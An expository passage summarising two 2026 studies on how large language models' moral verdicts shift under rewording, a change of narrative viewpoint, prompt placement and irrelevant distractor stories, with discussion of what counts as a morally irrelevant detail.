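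van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran such a test on 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. An AI model rewrote each dilemma in several ways, and four other models judged every version. Minor edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is no more than chance variation would explain, since the models contradicted themselves on 4 to 13% of dilemmas when they simply judged the same text three times. Retelling the story from another viewpoint, for example in the third person, changed 24.3%.

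If viewpoint is morally irrelevant, at least 12% of the verdicts in that comparison were wrong. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. However, the researchers also adapted the instructions to each format, so some of the apparent effect of viewpoint may come from the instructions. On a smaller set of unaltered dilemmas, moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts.

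The models chose among five verdicts, including "everyone is at fault" and "no one is at fault", so not every change was a reversal. Across all the edits, 58% of the changes altered whether the storyteller was to blame. Verdicts that blamed only the other person were the most stable, while those that blamed everyone or no one changed far more often. People may well also disagree about the dilemmas that received these less stable verdicts, so most of the contradictions the test reveals are likely to be in cases that lack a reference verdict.

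Irrelevant additions can also affect a verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about unrelated experiences, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2, a small model (three billion parameters), over 30% less likely on average to choose the action that followed ordinary moral rules. Neutral and pleasant stories also made it less likely to choose that action. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones reduced that likelihood by at most slightly over 10% in any model, so much of Llama's drop came from adding a story of any kind.

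The other models were steadier. For GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of those tested, many of the effects were not statistically significant. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to the stories.

Deciding that a detail is irrelevant is itself a value judgment, as Shaw and colleagues concede. They left out stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. Even the relevance of the mild stories can be disputed. According to one model's reasoning, a user who had just dealt with a dirty roommate might be in a bad mood, which could affect what the user did next. This is a fair prediction of behaviour but a poor reason to think the behaviour acceptable.

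People can often make this judgment even when they can't decide the case itself. Perhaps nobody knows whether a government should begin geoengineering, but almost everyone would agree that the answer doesn't depend on the weather on the day someone asks. But the least disputable edits are also the least revealing. Changing details like the weather barely affected the verdicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected. Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect, but some people would say that a first-person account deserves a different reading because the storyteller chose what to leave out.
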